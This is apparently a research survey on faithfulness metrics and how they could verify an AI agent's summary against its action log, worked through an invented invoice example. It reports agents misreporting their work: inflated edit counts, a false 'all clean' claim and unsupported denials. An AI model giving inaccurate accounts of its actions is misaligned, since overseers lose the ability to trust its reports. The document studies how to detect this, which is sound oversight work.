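| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
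| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

The average is 0.375, a low score for a bad summary, and a reader can see from the mismatched answers what to correct. But the summary gets half credit for naming the wrong man, because the two men share a surname.

### How well QAGS matched human judgment

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries of BBC articles from the XSUM collection. The XSUM summaries are single sentences that reword the article heavily. Three crowd workers judged every summary sentence. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on XSUM. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but allows more than two raters.

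On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, QAGS had a correlation of 54.5 with human ratings of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The best of the older metrics reached 29.7, and ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a human-written one, reached 17.7. On XSUM, QAGS reached only 17.5, not far above the next best metric at 13.2. Squaring the correlations shows that QAGS accounts for about 30% of the variation in human ratings on CNN and Daily Mail and about 3% on XSUM.

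XSUM was difficult partly because of its data. Its summaries often included facts, such as first names, that the article lacked, so the researchers had to paste the original summary back into the article before anyone could judge the rest. Low agreement among the annotators also limited how well any metric could perform.

The 54.5 may also overstate how well QAGS works. All the CNN and Daily Mail summaries came from one system, and Wang and colleagues suspect that QAGS did well because such systems tend to fuse two sentences into a false one, which changes the answers. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) ran their own implementation of QAGS on 16 systems' summaries of articles from the same two outlets, and its correlation with human consistency ratings was only 20.4.

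More questions helped, with most of the gain between 10 and 20:

| Number of questions | CNN and Daily Mail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 57.9 | 17.7 |

The gain on XSUM was small, probably because a one-sentence summary has few noun phrases and the extra questions are mostly rewordings of earlier ones. Claims in an action summary are about as short as an XSUM summary.

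Training the QAGS question writer on Wikipedia instead of news lowered the correlations only slightly, to 51.5 and 15.3. This suggests that QAGS can handle a move from one kind of edited prose to another, but a list of shell commands differs from CNN articles much more than Wikipedia does. The answering model with the highest score on a standard question-answering test produced a lower correlation (51.4) than the one with the lowest score (55.2).

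Wang and colleagues also checked 400 of the XSUM questions by hand. About 9% of the questions made no sense. The answering model gave a wrong answer in 32.5% of cases when it used the article and in under 2% when it used the summary. In another 8%, both answers were right but used different words, so F1 scored them as a mismatch. For example, "Where were the birds found?" produced "six separate catacombs" from an article and "ancient Egypt" from its summary, which scored 0. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two weaknesses of all question-answering metrics: they depend on two fallible models, and running both takes a lot of computation.

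### Questions from the summary, the source or both

A check that draws its questions from the summary tests what the summary says. Drawing them from the source can also reveal what the summary leaves out.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) appeared in the same year as QAGS and also takes its questions from the summary. It masks a phrase in a summary sentence and has a model turn the rest into a question, so "Sally was born in 1958" becomes "When was Sally born?" The masked phrase is the expected answer, and the answering model reads only the source. FEQA's correlation with human judgment was 32.0 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 26.3 on XSUM. These figures cannot be compared with those for QAGS because Durmus and colleagues left out sentences copied from the article, which are the easiest to verify.

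In a sample of 100 questions, F1, which measures word overlap, penalized a correct answer in 16% of cases. For example, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" have an F1 of 0.50. "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" have the same score, so no F1 cut-off could separate the right answer from the wrong one.

QuestEval asks from both sides. Its precision half works like QAGS, and its recall half takes questions from the source and tests whether the summary can answer them, which makes it relevant to omissions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

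$$\text{QuestEval} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Adding the second set of questions made the score worse at judging faithfulness alone. On the summaries from 16 systems, the precision half had a correlation of 46.5 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 42.0 for the combined score. On XSUM, the correlations were 32.7 and 29.0. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection in principle, that a summary can lose marks for leaving something out even if everything it says is right. A checker for action summaries should therefore report the scores from the two sets of questions separately.

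QuestEval's precision half scored 46.5 and QAGS scored 20.4, although both follow the same procedure. Differences in the models and their training must account for much of the gap.

### Better ways to compare answers

Fabbri and colleagues split question-answering checks into four steps, which were selecting answers, writing questions, answering them and comparing the results. They then changed the method for one step at a time while holding the others constant. The method for writing questions and the handling of unanswerable questions mattered most.

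QAFactEval discards any question that a model cannot answer from the summary, since such a question is probably garbled. If the source has no answer to a remaining question, that question scores 0. Otherwise, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of answers scores how well the source's answer matches the summary's, instead of measuring word overlap. In one example, the source says that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary says that they beat the Bucks. The two texts give different answers to the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", and the answers score 0.20.

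QAFactEval improved on earlier question-answering checks by 14% on average across the six collections that Laban and colleagues had assembled, one of which had corrected labels. It also outperformed SummaC, and combining it with entailment scores improved results further.

Another check, Q², uses an NLI model to compare the answers, with the source's answer as the premise and the summary's answer as the hypothesis. *TRUE* (2022) tested it on 11 datasets, which included summaries, chatbot replies and fact-checking claims. The paper measured how often a check scored a consistent text higher than an inconsistent one; guessing would give 50%. On the nine datasets that allowed a fair comparison, Q² averaged 80.7%, a large NLI model reading the whole source 81.5%, zero-shot SummaC 81.4% and QuestEval 71.4%. Averaging the scores of the top three raised the result to 86.0%, which suggests that question-answering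 and NLI checks make different mistakes.

*TRUE* also shows how averaging over questions can hide an error. A source reported that police had interviewed a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text said the claims were about her working illegally. Nearly every question had the same answer in both texts, so Q² gave the generated text a high score. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest question score instead of the average, though this also rejects more good texts. For a user checking an agent's work, a list of the mismatched answers would be more useful than either score.

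### Versions built on language models

A general language model can now write the questions and answer them without separate training for either task. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write 4 to 10 questions about a summary, including "how" and "why" questions that could not be generated from a list of names. The model then answers each question from the source or marks it unanswerable. If the summary's answer and the source's answer have a similarity of 0.6 or less, the pair scores 0. The check also returns each mismatch along with the source's answer, which a model can use to correct the summary.

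Nguyen and colleagues' tests included the two sets of summaries that Wang and colleagues had used for QAGS. They report Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how often a metric and the human raters put two summaries in the same order with how often they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1 but is usually lower than the correlations above. The best versions of the new check reached 0.311 on the CNN and Daily Mail set and 0.203 on XSUM, compared with 0.173 and 0.182 for QuestEval. If no summaries tie, 0.203 means the metric orders about 60% of pairs as people do.

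The models in this experiment had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes when answering from a long source, the weakest step in QAGS, but it could not improve the poor agreement among the XSUM annotators. Word overlap, the older way of comparing answers, surprisingly beat a measure of similar meaning on both sets, by 0.311 to 0.181 on the first and 0.191 to 0.002 on XSUM.

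QAGS is still in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), for example, describes QAGS and QuestEval as ways to evaluate summaries in low-resource languages.

### Questions about the invoice log

The invoice summary shows how these checks would work on an action log. The questions and answers below are invented examples of the kind QAGS is designed to produce. The last column gives the score a careful human reader would want.

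| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the log | F1 | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who renamed the April file? | the agent | the user | 0.00 | 0 |
| What did the agent correct? | a typing error | no answer | 0.00 | 0 |
| What did the agent change? | a cell | cell D14 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Which file did the agent change? | the March sheet | march.xlsx | 0.00 | 1 |
| Who did the agent email? | Dana | Dana | 1.00 | 0 |

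The average is 0.33. That looks like a sound verdict on a bad summary, but only the first two scores are right.

The first question reveals that the summary names the wrong actor, and its two answers show what to correct. The check could still have missed the error. The summary says "It renamed the April file", so the question writer has to work out that "it" means the agent, which is named only in the first sentence, and then ask about the second. The score also depends on ignoring the word "the". If it counted, "the agent" and "the user" would score 0.50 despite naming different actors.

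The check fails worst on the email, because QAGS takes its answers from noun phrases and the error is in the verb. "Dana", "the March sheet" and "the agent" all lead to questions that assume the agent sent an email, so no question tests whether it did. An answering model could mark the question about the recipient as unanswerable, since the log records only a draft, but these models often fail to detect unanswerable questions, and "Dana" appears in entry 7. If someone corrected "emailed" to "drafted an email to", the answer would still be "Dana" and the score would still be 1.

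Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), a language model writes such questions from the summary, and a "yes" based on one text and a "no" based on the other count as an inconsistency. The question "Did the agent email the March sheet to Dana?" would check the disputed verb directly against the log. But this question only restates the claim, so the method then differs little from asking a model judge whether the log supports the claim.

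File names cause false alarms. "The March sheet" and "march.xlsx" refer to the same file but share no words once the program deletes the punctuation and splits the text at spaces. A full path has the same problem, because "/home/ana/invoices/march.xlsx" becomes one long word that doesn't match "march.xlsx". Splitting at slashes and dots instead can make different files look alike. The paths to march.xlsx and april.xlsx in that folder would share four words out of five and score 0.80.

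Cell references have the same problem. "Cell D14" and "cell D41" score 0.50, while "cell D14" and "D14" score 0.67, so a wrong cell lowers the score only slightly more than a missing word does. Bare numbers are safer because 410 and 140 count as different words and score 0.

Like SummaC, QAGS also misses the deletion in entry 6, because no question concerns it.

### The nearest published use on a log

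No published study seems to have tested QAGS on action logs, though a small test in an appendix could easily go unnoticed. The nearest use is in an appendix to *Dealog* (Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026). In that system, five language-model agents answer questions about tables, text and images by posting what they find to a shared log. An entry might give two revenue figures from a table or quote a sentence from a report, so the log contains evidence for an answer rather than a record of actions on a computer.

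Chakraborty and colleagues ran the system with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions from FeTaQA, a collection about tables, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Measure of the system's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.63 |
| QAGS, weighted version | 0.68 |
| Share of names and numbers traceable to a log entry, by wording | 0.72 |
| The same, with an NLI model to recognize paraphrases | 0.78 |

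One model judge rated 76 of 100 answers as supported, and another rated 73. The researchers cite the QAGS scores as evidence that the answers are well grounded and that the wording-based measure mainly penalizes paraphrase. But a QAGS score of 0.63 could come from unsupported details, failures of the answering model, or correct answers worded differently. Without human verdicts on the same answers, we can't tell from the score how faithful the answers are or how well QAGS works on a log.

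## Turning a log into text the checks can read

The invoice log above is already in English. In a real log file, three of its entries might look like this:

| Entry | Actor | Operation | Target | Details | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | agent | set_cell | march.xlsx, D14 | 410 → 140 | 0 |
| 5 | user | rename | april.xlsx | april_old.xlsx | 0 |
| 6 | agent | delete | april_old.xlsx | | 0 |

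The exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and 0 usually means success. The models inside SummaC and QAGS were trained on prose, with little log text like this. The simplest adaptation is to rewrite the log as sentences without changing the models.

### One sentence for each fact

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, did this for programs that describe structured data, such as a restaurant's entry in a database. Each fact in their data is a triple with a subject, a predicate and an object, for example (Blue Spice | eat type | pub). Their check for unsupported content has three steps:

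1. Put each triple into a template for its predicate. "[Subject] is a [object]" gives "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. Join all the resulting sentences into one premise.
3. Give the NLI model the generated description as the hypothesis. The description passes if entailment is the most probable of the three labels.

In one example, the premise is "Blue Spice is a pub. Blue Spice is located in the riverside." The description mentions the riverside but adds that you can bring your kids. The model scored entailment at 0.11 and contradiction at 0.72, so the check flagged the description. Neutral would have been the better label, since neither fact rules out children. The check then runs in the opposite direction to find facts that the description leaves out. Each description therefore gets one of four verdicts: correct, omission, hallucination, or both faults.

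Dušek and Kasner used a standard NLI model trained on MNLI and did not train it further. They tested the check on 13,230 restaurant descriptions from 21 systems, using a pattern-matching script for the reference verdicts. The check gave the same four-way verdict as the script 91.1% of the time with eight hand-written templates, and 84.6% of the time with one generic template for everything, "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]". The generic template's clumsier sentences mainly caused false alarms. The script confirmed 91.0% of the check's alarms with the hand-written templates and 76.8% with the generic one.

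Results were weaker on WebNLG, a collection of facts about topics from airports to food. Accuracy, measured against crowd workers' ratings, was a little over 75%. The researchers extracted their templates automatically from existing descriptions, and some fit badly, including one that produced "René Goscinny was French people." These templates did barely better than the generic one.

The reference verdicts were also unreliable. Dušek and Kasner read 100 disagreements from each test and judged the check correct in 42 of the WebNLG cases and 45 of the restaurant cases. If the restaurant sample is typical, the true four-way accuracy there was around 95%.

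The method did less well on varied wording. On two smaller sets with expert labels, it scored 97.8% on the output of one restaurant system but 60.0% on descriptions written by people. Today's language models write more like people than like the restaurant systems of 2020, so the lower figure may better predict how the method would do on action summaries. A newer NLI model would presumably narrow the gap.

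### Templates for log entries

A log entry usually has more parts than a triple. The rename in entry 5, for example, has an actor, an old name and a new name. The generic template would also turn entry 6 into "The delete of agent is april_old.xlsx." Somebody therefore has to write a template for each operation, which is feasible for an agent with twenty tools.

The template must also include the result of each action. If entry 6 had an exit code of 1, the deletion would have failed, and "The agent deletes april_old.xlsx" would wrongly support a claim that the file is gone. The template should instead produce "The agent tried to delete april_old.xlsx, but the command failed."

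Success codes can mislead too. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and filtered the output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent announced that everything was clean. The line showed only that the check had run, and a later run found a formatting error. If a template had turned this entry into "The check passed", the evidence used to check the agent's summary would have contained the same mistake.

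Shell commands are the hardest entries to convert and the largest group in the coding logs described earlier. A single line can rename a file, delete it and upload the rest of the folder, and no set of templates covers every such line. A language model could translate commands into English, but the checker would then treat any mistranslation as evidence. It seems safer to give the checker both the original command and the translation.

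### Putting questions to the data

Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, took the opposite approach and trained the models to read the data. Their starting point was QuestEval, which asks questions from both the source and the summary. Its models had learned from questions about text, and writing new questions for every kind of table would have been expensive. The researchers generated them instead:

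1. They trained a question writer on an existing collection of questions about text.
2. They took a dataset that pairs tables with written descriptions, and had the question writer produce questions and answers from each description.
3. They replaced each description with its table, which left a table, a question and an answer.
4. They trained new models on these examples to write and answer questions from the table, which the models read as one long string.

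They also stopped comparing answers by word overlap, because a table may contain "Place of birth: France" where the description has "French". They used BERTScore instead, which compares a language model's representations of the words in context, so related words can match.

On WebNLG, the scores correlated with human ratings of accuracy at 73.5 (out of 100). The best older metric reached 64.0, and it needed a human-written description for comparison. On WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia biographies with their fact boxes, the correlation was only 18.2. WikiBio's tables average about 12 facts and have as many as 86, while WebNLG's average 4.5. With models trained on restaurant data, the correlation was almost as high on WebNLG (71.5), but the 15.8 on WikiBio was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The method transfers to data with a similar structure, but an action log is structured very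 differently.

Training such models on logs would require logs paired with reliable descriptions. Coding agents' own reports would be a poor choice because more than a third of those in Yang and colleagues' sample contained an unfaithful claim, and models trained on them would learn to give answers that the log does not contain. A general language model can read the raw fields without this training, so the method is less necessary than it was in 2021.

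### Claims that no single entry settles

Suppose that every entry is now a good English sentence and that the NLI model never makes a mistake about a single entry. SummaC's zero-shot rule gives each claim the highest score that any one entry gives it. With the invoice log, that rule would still be wrong about all five of these claims:

| Claim | True? | Entries that settle it | Verdict from the best single entry |
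|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed one file and deleted another. | Yes | 3, 4 and 6 | Unsupported |
| The April file is now called april_old.xlsx. | No | 5 and 6 | Supported by entry 5 |
| The agent took seven actions. | Yes | All eight | Unsupported |
| The agent deleted april_old.xlsx before it drafted the email. | Yes | 6 and 7 | Unsupported |
| The agent never opened the April file. | Yes, if the log is complete | All eight | Unsupported |

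The second claim is the most dangerous because the check passes it. Entry 6 makes the claim false, but entry 5 entails it, and taking the maximum score across entries keeps only entry 5's score.

The cause is the maximum, $\max_i E_{ij}$, which doesn't change when entries are shuffled or repeated. It therefore can't distinguish "before" from "after", or one deletion from ten. SummaC's trained variant does react to repeated entries, because it counts how many scores fall into each range, but those counts don't measure the number of events, and it also ignores the order of entries. Combining the claims' scores differently doesn't help either, because each claim's own score is already wrong. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried one such change in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, using a summary's lowest sentence score instead of the average.

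Splitting claims into separate facts lets the first claim pass, since entry 3 supports "The agent changed a file" and entry 6 supports "The agent deleted a file". But it drops the order of events from the fourth claim. The agent deleted april_old.xlsx and drafted an email, and both facts are true whichever came first, so the false version with "after" would also pass.

Laban and colleagues acknowledged that SummaC might miss support for a sentence that combines several source sentences. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) measured how common such sentences are by matching words between summaries and sources. In the four collections they report in most detail, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences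 did not fit within a window of five sentences. Action summaries probably combine even more, because a typical coding report has four claims for 59 actions.

### Larger blocks

One remedy is to give the NLI model several entries at a time. Blocks of two entries (1–2, 3–4 and so on) put the rename and the deletion together, so a good model would reject the second claim. They don't help with the first claim, because the edit and the deletion are in different blocks. Blocks of four also separate the edit from the deletion.

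With overlapping windows of four entries, one window covers entries 3 to 6, which solves that problem, but another covers entries 2 to 5 and ends with the rename. That second window entails that the April file is now called april_old.xlsx, and taking the maximum selects it. Adding more windows makes this worse, because each one may include an action without its reversal. A claim about an object's current state can be checked safely only if the model's input includes everything that happened to the object.

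Experiments on ordinary summaries haven't found one best passage size. *FIZZ* (2024) widened the source passage to a maximum of three sentences. A maximum of four raised the average score but lowered the score on CNN summaries and took more computation. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) found that adding context to the premise sometimes works better than splitting the text more finely. For a log as short as the invoice example, the whole log is the best premise.

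### Retrieving the entries that matter

For a longer log, a check can first select the relevant entries and then use them together as the premise. Zhang and colleagues' method, InFusE, ranks the source sentences by how strongly they entail the claim, and also by how strongly the claim entails them. It adds them to the premise one at a time and stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls, so the number of sentences in the premise can vary from claim to claim.

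They measured how often a check scores a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 50%, and averaged the results over seven kinds of summary:

| Premise | Average |
|---|---|
| Whole document | 58.7% |
| Fixed number of retrieved sentences | 62.6% |
| One sentence (SummaC, zero-shot) | 63.8% |
| Variable number of sentences (InFusE) | 65.8% |

InFusE improves on SummaC by about two points, but it scored only 52.2% on summaries of meetings. It may also do poorly on logs, which are even less like news than meetings are.

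InFusE should handle the first test claim. The deletion supports half of the claim, adding the edit supports the other half, and the neutral probability falls each time. InFusE would probably fail on the second claim. Entry 5 already entails it, so the neutral probability starts near zero and the method would likely stop before adding entry 6.

Schuster and colleagues' method looks for contradicting evidence as well. For each label $y$, it finds the highest probability that any source sentence $i$ gives to that label:

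$$\bar{p}_y = \max_i p_{y,i}$$

If the entailment or contradiction score exceeds 0.5, the higher of the two determines the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is neutral. A second version joins the sentences that most strongly support the claim and those that most strongly contradict it into one premise, then runs the model again. The researchers tested both versions on contracts that averaged 80 sentences, using a model with no training on contracts. The second run raised the average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.53.

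This is closer to what a log requires, but the second test claim exposes two problems. The first is that entry 6 is hard to find, because "The agent deletes april_old.xlsx" hardly contradicts, on its own, the claim that the April file has that name. A reader sees the contradiction only by remembering that a deleted file no longer has a name.

The other problem is the order of sentences in the premise. Schuster and colleagues arrange the retrieved sentences by score and label, run the model a second time with the supporting and contradicting groups swapped, and average the results. This makes sense for a contract, where all the clauses apply at once, but in a log, one of the two runs would put the deletion before the rename. A version for logs should restore the retrieved entries to their original order and run the model once.

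### Replaying the log

Another remedy is to work out what state the log leaves things in. A program starts with whatever the log reveals about each object and applies the entries one by one:

| After entry | April file | Cell D14 in march.xlsx | Email to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not yet mentioned | 140, saved | none recorded |
| 5 | exists as april_old.xlsx | 140, saved | none recorded |
| 6 | deleted | 140, saved | none recorded |
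| 8 | deleted | 140, saved | saved as a draft |

Templates can then turn the last row into sentences such as "The April file no longer exists." That sentence directly contradicts the second test claim, so a retrieval method can find it without connecting two entries.

The check must still not pass the claim because of entry 5. One way to prevent this is to compare claims about the present ("is now called") only with the final state, and claims about events ("the user renamed the file") only with the entries. Some claims need both comparisons. For example, "The agent fixed the total in the March sheet" describes an edit and also implies that the new figure is still there.

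Nobody seems to have published a test of a faithfulness metric that works this way. The nearest precedent is a rule Yang and colleagues gave their human annotators, who could use a later check as evidence about a claim only if it concerned the same object under the same conditions and in the same state, allowing for any changes in between. Even the annotators could not always establish the relevant state from the records, and a program would fail in the same cases.

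A replay also depends on knowing what each command does, which is easy for a rename. An installer may or may not create a certain file, so the program has to assume an outcome or leave the state unknown. Looking in the folder itself avoids the assumption, but it tests whether the claim is true, not whether the log supports it, and somebody may have changed the folder after the log ended.

### Counting with a query

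Checking a count doesn't require a language model if the claim is precise enough, because a log is already a table. For the invoice log, a database query that counts the rows where the actor is the agent returns 7, which confirms the third test claim.

Deciding what to count is harder. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a tool that translates numerical claims into database queries. One example is the claim, from a news article about suspended American football players, that one lifetime ban was for gambling. A query that counts lifetime bans for gambling returns 1, but a query that counts all suspensions for gambling returns 5 and would make the correct claim look false.

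AggChecker therefore runs many candidate queries and gives each a probability. The probability depends on the wording of the claim, on the other claims in the article, and on whether the query returns the claimed number. A matching number is a useful clue because most published claims are right. The researchers tested the tool on 392 claims in 53 articles and found errors in about a third of the articles. People using it checked articles about six times faster than people writing their own queries.

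The same clue could make the tool too lenient on action summaries, where the numbers are small. For the claim "The agent changed two files," a query counting edited spreadsheets would return one, but a query counting save operations and a query counting files edited or deleted would both return two and confirm the claim. It would help users to see the query along with the verdict.

Current language models can write the query. *CRAFT* (2026) prompts a model for the shortest query that would verify a statement about a table. For action summaries, such queries could expose exact-sounding numbers that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" where the log showed a few edits and a commit (a saved set of changes). Their method would not have counted the edits, because it matched each claim to at most one log entry.

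Counting log entries isn't enough to check a count that describes a state. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. A query over the agent's actions would return 4, and the other 6 can only be found in the list of files that existed beforehand.

Research on tables also offers a way to combine queries with entailment checks. For *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 118,000 statements about 16,000 Wikipedia tables and compared two ways to check them. One turned the table into text and treated the task as NLI, which suited paraphrases but not arithmetic. The other searched combinations of about 50 operations, such as counting and filtering, for a small program that expressed the statement, then ran that program on the table. The two were about equally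 accurate, and at the time both were far worse than people.

*Program Enhanced Fact Verification with Verbalization and Graph Attention Network* (2020) combined the approaches by running a program and using templates to write the operation and its result as text for the model. For the invoice log, the program could add "The agent took seven actions" to the premise, and an ordinary entailment check would pass the third claim. A program could also compare the positions of entries 6 and 7 and add a sentence stating that the deletion came first.

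### Claims that something did not happen

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 5.3% of the claims in coding agents' reports said the agent had not done something, such as "I did not modify the config". Though rare, these claims can matter because users may rely on them to decide what is safe to ignore. Logs have no entries for actions that never happened, so a check that looks for a log entry that entails the claim will reject these denials whether they are true or false.

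The check should look for a contradiction instead. If the summary claims that the agent deleted nothing, entry 6 alone refutes it. If no entry contradicts the claim, the verdict depends on whether the log is complete.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out the logic for claims that every action of some kind followed a rule, for example that a person approved every external email. "The agent never opened the April file" has the same form, since it means that every action was something other than opening that file. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

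- Contradicted: the records establish at least one exception.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and each of those actions follows the rule.
- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

A single log entry can refute such a claim, but supporting it requires a log with full coverage. The researchers prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent did only what the invoice log shows. In the other, it also opened the April file through a route that the log does not capture. The log is identical in both, so any check that reads only the log must return the same verdict. Because the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, "undecidable" is the only verdict that avoids an error in either case.

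A signed log can still be missing entries. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes verification, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The signature protects only the entries in the log, so it can't show that one was never written. They also cite an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, caught none of them when the agent's own software kept the log. A separate log kept outside that software caught all 28.

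Even a log of every command can leave out effects. An agent might run a cleanup script that deletes forty files, and the log would contain only one entry with the script's name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a denial as supported if no entry touched the file named in the denial. That rule is reasonable for a large survey, but it can miss a command that deletes every spreadsheet in a folder, including april_old.xlsx, without naming each file.

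*TabFact* left out the neutral label because its workers too often confused "neutral" with "refuted". A checker for action summaries can't safely omit it. The checker could report a claim that an action didn't happen as "supported if this log is complete", and drop the condition only when an independent record, such as the mail server's, confirms that the log is complete. Counts need the same condition, because an unrecorded action would make "seven actions" false.

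### Logs that do not fit

A typical coding session of 59 actions would come to roughly 700 words if each action became a 12-word sentence. That is too long for MiniCheck's premise of about 500 words but fits easily in Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Tool output is harder to fit. One test run or opened file can add thousands of words, and a few dozen of those would exceed even the larger model's 32,000-token limit.

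Schuster and colleagues' model could read 512 tokens and was trained mostly on premises with fewer than 110. With short claims, it remained accurate on premises much longer than those, but got much worse near 512 tokens, where the software began to cut off the end of the text. When premises exceeded the limit, its F1 score on short claims was 0.21 with the truncated document and 0.41 when it read every sentence separately. Newer models can read more text but still have a limit. The end is the worst part of a log to lose because it holds the final state. For example, cutting the invoice log after entry 5 would keep the rename and lose the deletion.

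Splitting a long log into consecutive chunks and taking the highest score brings back the earlier failures, because the rename may be in one chunk and the deletion in another. Grouping entries by the object they affect would work better. For a claim about the April file, the checker would read only the entries about that file, in order. Chen and colleagues similarly shortened their tables by keeping only the columns the statement mentioned.

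The grouping has to follow renames, because a search for "april.xlsx" finds entry 5 but not entry 6, which contains only the new name. Claims about the whole session, such as "The agent took seven actions", have no single object to group by, so a query over the complete log is still the best way to check them.

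## Omissions

SummaC and QAGS both miss the agent's deletion of the April file in entry 6 because they start from the summary and never check whether a given log entry appears in it.

Leaving things out can even raise a score. The example summary from Laban and colleagues scored much higher without its unsupported third sentence. The score should rise in that case, but it can also rise when a summary loses important information. Dropping the first of the two invoice sentences in the SummaC matrix raises the average from 0.56 to 0.74, but the user would then not learn from the summary that the agent had changed a figure.

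By design, QAGS does not penalize omissions. Wang and colleagues note that their ideal score is highest when the summary contains a subset of the source's information and gives the same answers as the source. "The agent opened the folder Invoices" would do very well on both checks. If a developer used either score to train a summarizer, the model could improve its score by leaving out whatever was hard to support.

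### Running the checks in reverse

An entailment model can be used to check for omissions by taking the summary as the premise and a fact from the source as the hypothesis. Dušek and Kasner test each fact separately, so the result shows which ones are missing. In their example, a description of Blue Spice mentions only the riverside and children. With that description as the premise, the model gave "Blue Spice is located in the riverside" an entailment probability of 0.97 and "Blue Spice is a pub" only 0.04, so the check reported the pub as an omission.

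On the invoice log, a reversed check would catch the deletion, but it would catch much else too. A careful reader would give these verdicts:

| Log entry | Does the summary entail it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the folder Invoices. | No |
| 2. The agent opens march.xlsx. | Yes, since it changed a cell there |
| 3. The agent changes cell D14 from 410 to 140. | No, the summary gives neither the cell nor the figures |
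| 4. The agent saves march.xlsx. | No |
| 5. The user renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx. | No, the summary credits the agent |
| 6. The agent deletes april_old.xlsx. | No |
| 7. The agent drafts an email to Dana with march.xlsx attached. | Yes, if emailing implies drafting |
| 8. The agent saves the draft. | No |

The check flags six of the eight entries and gives the deletion no more weight than opening a folder. In a typical coding session, with 59 actions and four claims, the list of omissions would be almost as long as the log.

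In a footnote, Dušek and Kasner limit the two-way check to tasks in which the text should include every fact, such as their restaurant descriptions. If the writer has to choose which facts to include, they recommend checking only for unsupported content, or running the reversed check on an explicit list of the chosen facts. The writer of an action summary always has to choose, so the reversed check is useful only with such a list.

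Question-answering checks can run in reverse too, as the recall half of QuestEval does with its questions from the source. Scialom and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Rec}(D,S) = \frac{\sum_{q} W(q,D)\,\big(1 - Q_A(\epsilon \mid S,q)\big)}{\sum_{q} W(q,D)}$$

Here $D$ is the source, $S$ is the summary, and $W(q,D)$ is the weight of question $q$. $Q_A(\epsilon \mid S,q)$ is the probability the answering model assigns to the summary containing no answer to $q$.

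The formula gives a summary credit for having any answer, even a wrong one. Scialom and colleagues chose this because word overlap scores "ACL" as zero against "Association for Computational Linguistics" in the source. On the invoice log, the question "Who renamed april.xlsx?" would count as covered because the summary answers it, wrongly, with "the agent", and only the precision half of the formula could catch that error.

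The weights come from a model that learned which questions human-written news summaries tend to answer. Such weights are useful in principle. On summaries from 16 systems, the share of questions that were important and answered had a correlation of 37.6 (out of 100) with human ratings of relevance, compared with −5.7 for the share that were unimportant and answered. However, the learned weights raised the full score's correlation with relevance only from 37.5 to 39.2. Learning weights for logs this way would again require a large collection of reliable log summaries.

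Nguyen and colleagues have a language model write questions about a document in order of importance. They measure coverage as the share of these questions that can be answered from the summary. They then give the summarizer the unanswered questions as a list of what to add.

### Why missing facts are hard to notice

Even with a list, it is hard to tell whether a summary covers a given fact. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they included one chosen fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision. They measured how often a check gave an incomplete summary a higher omission score than a complete one, where guessing gives 50%. Of the eight existing approaches they tried, several of them adapted, reversed entailment on the chosen fact did best, at only 64.0%.

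Their own method alters the source. It replaces the fact with a plausible alternative and measures how much less likely the summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X_{\text{CF}})$$

$X$ is the original source, $X_{\text{CF}}$ is the altered one, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary's tokens. If the summary mentions the fact, $\Delta$ should be large. In the invoice log, one could change entry 6 to "The agent copies april_old.xlsx". The summary should stay about as likely, which would show that it doesn't cover the entry.

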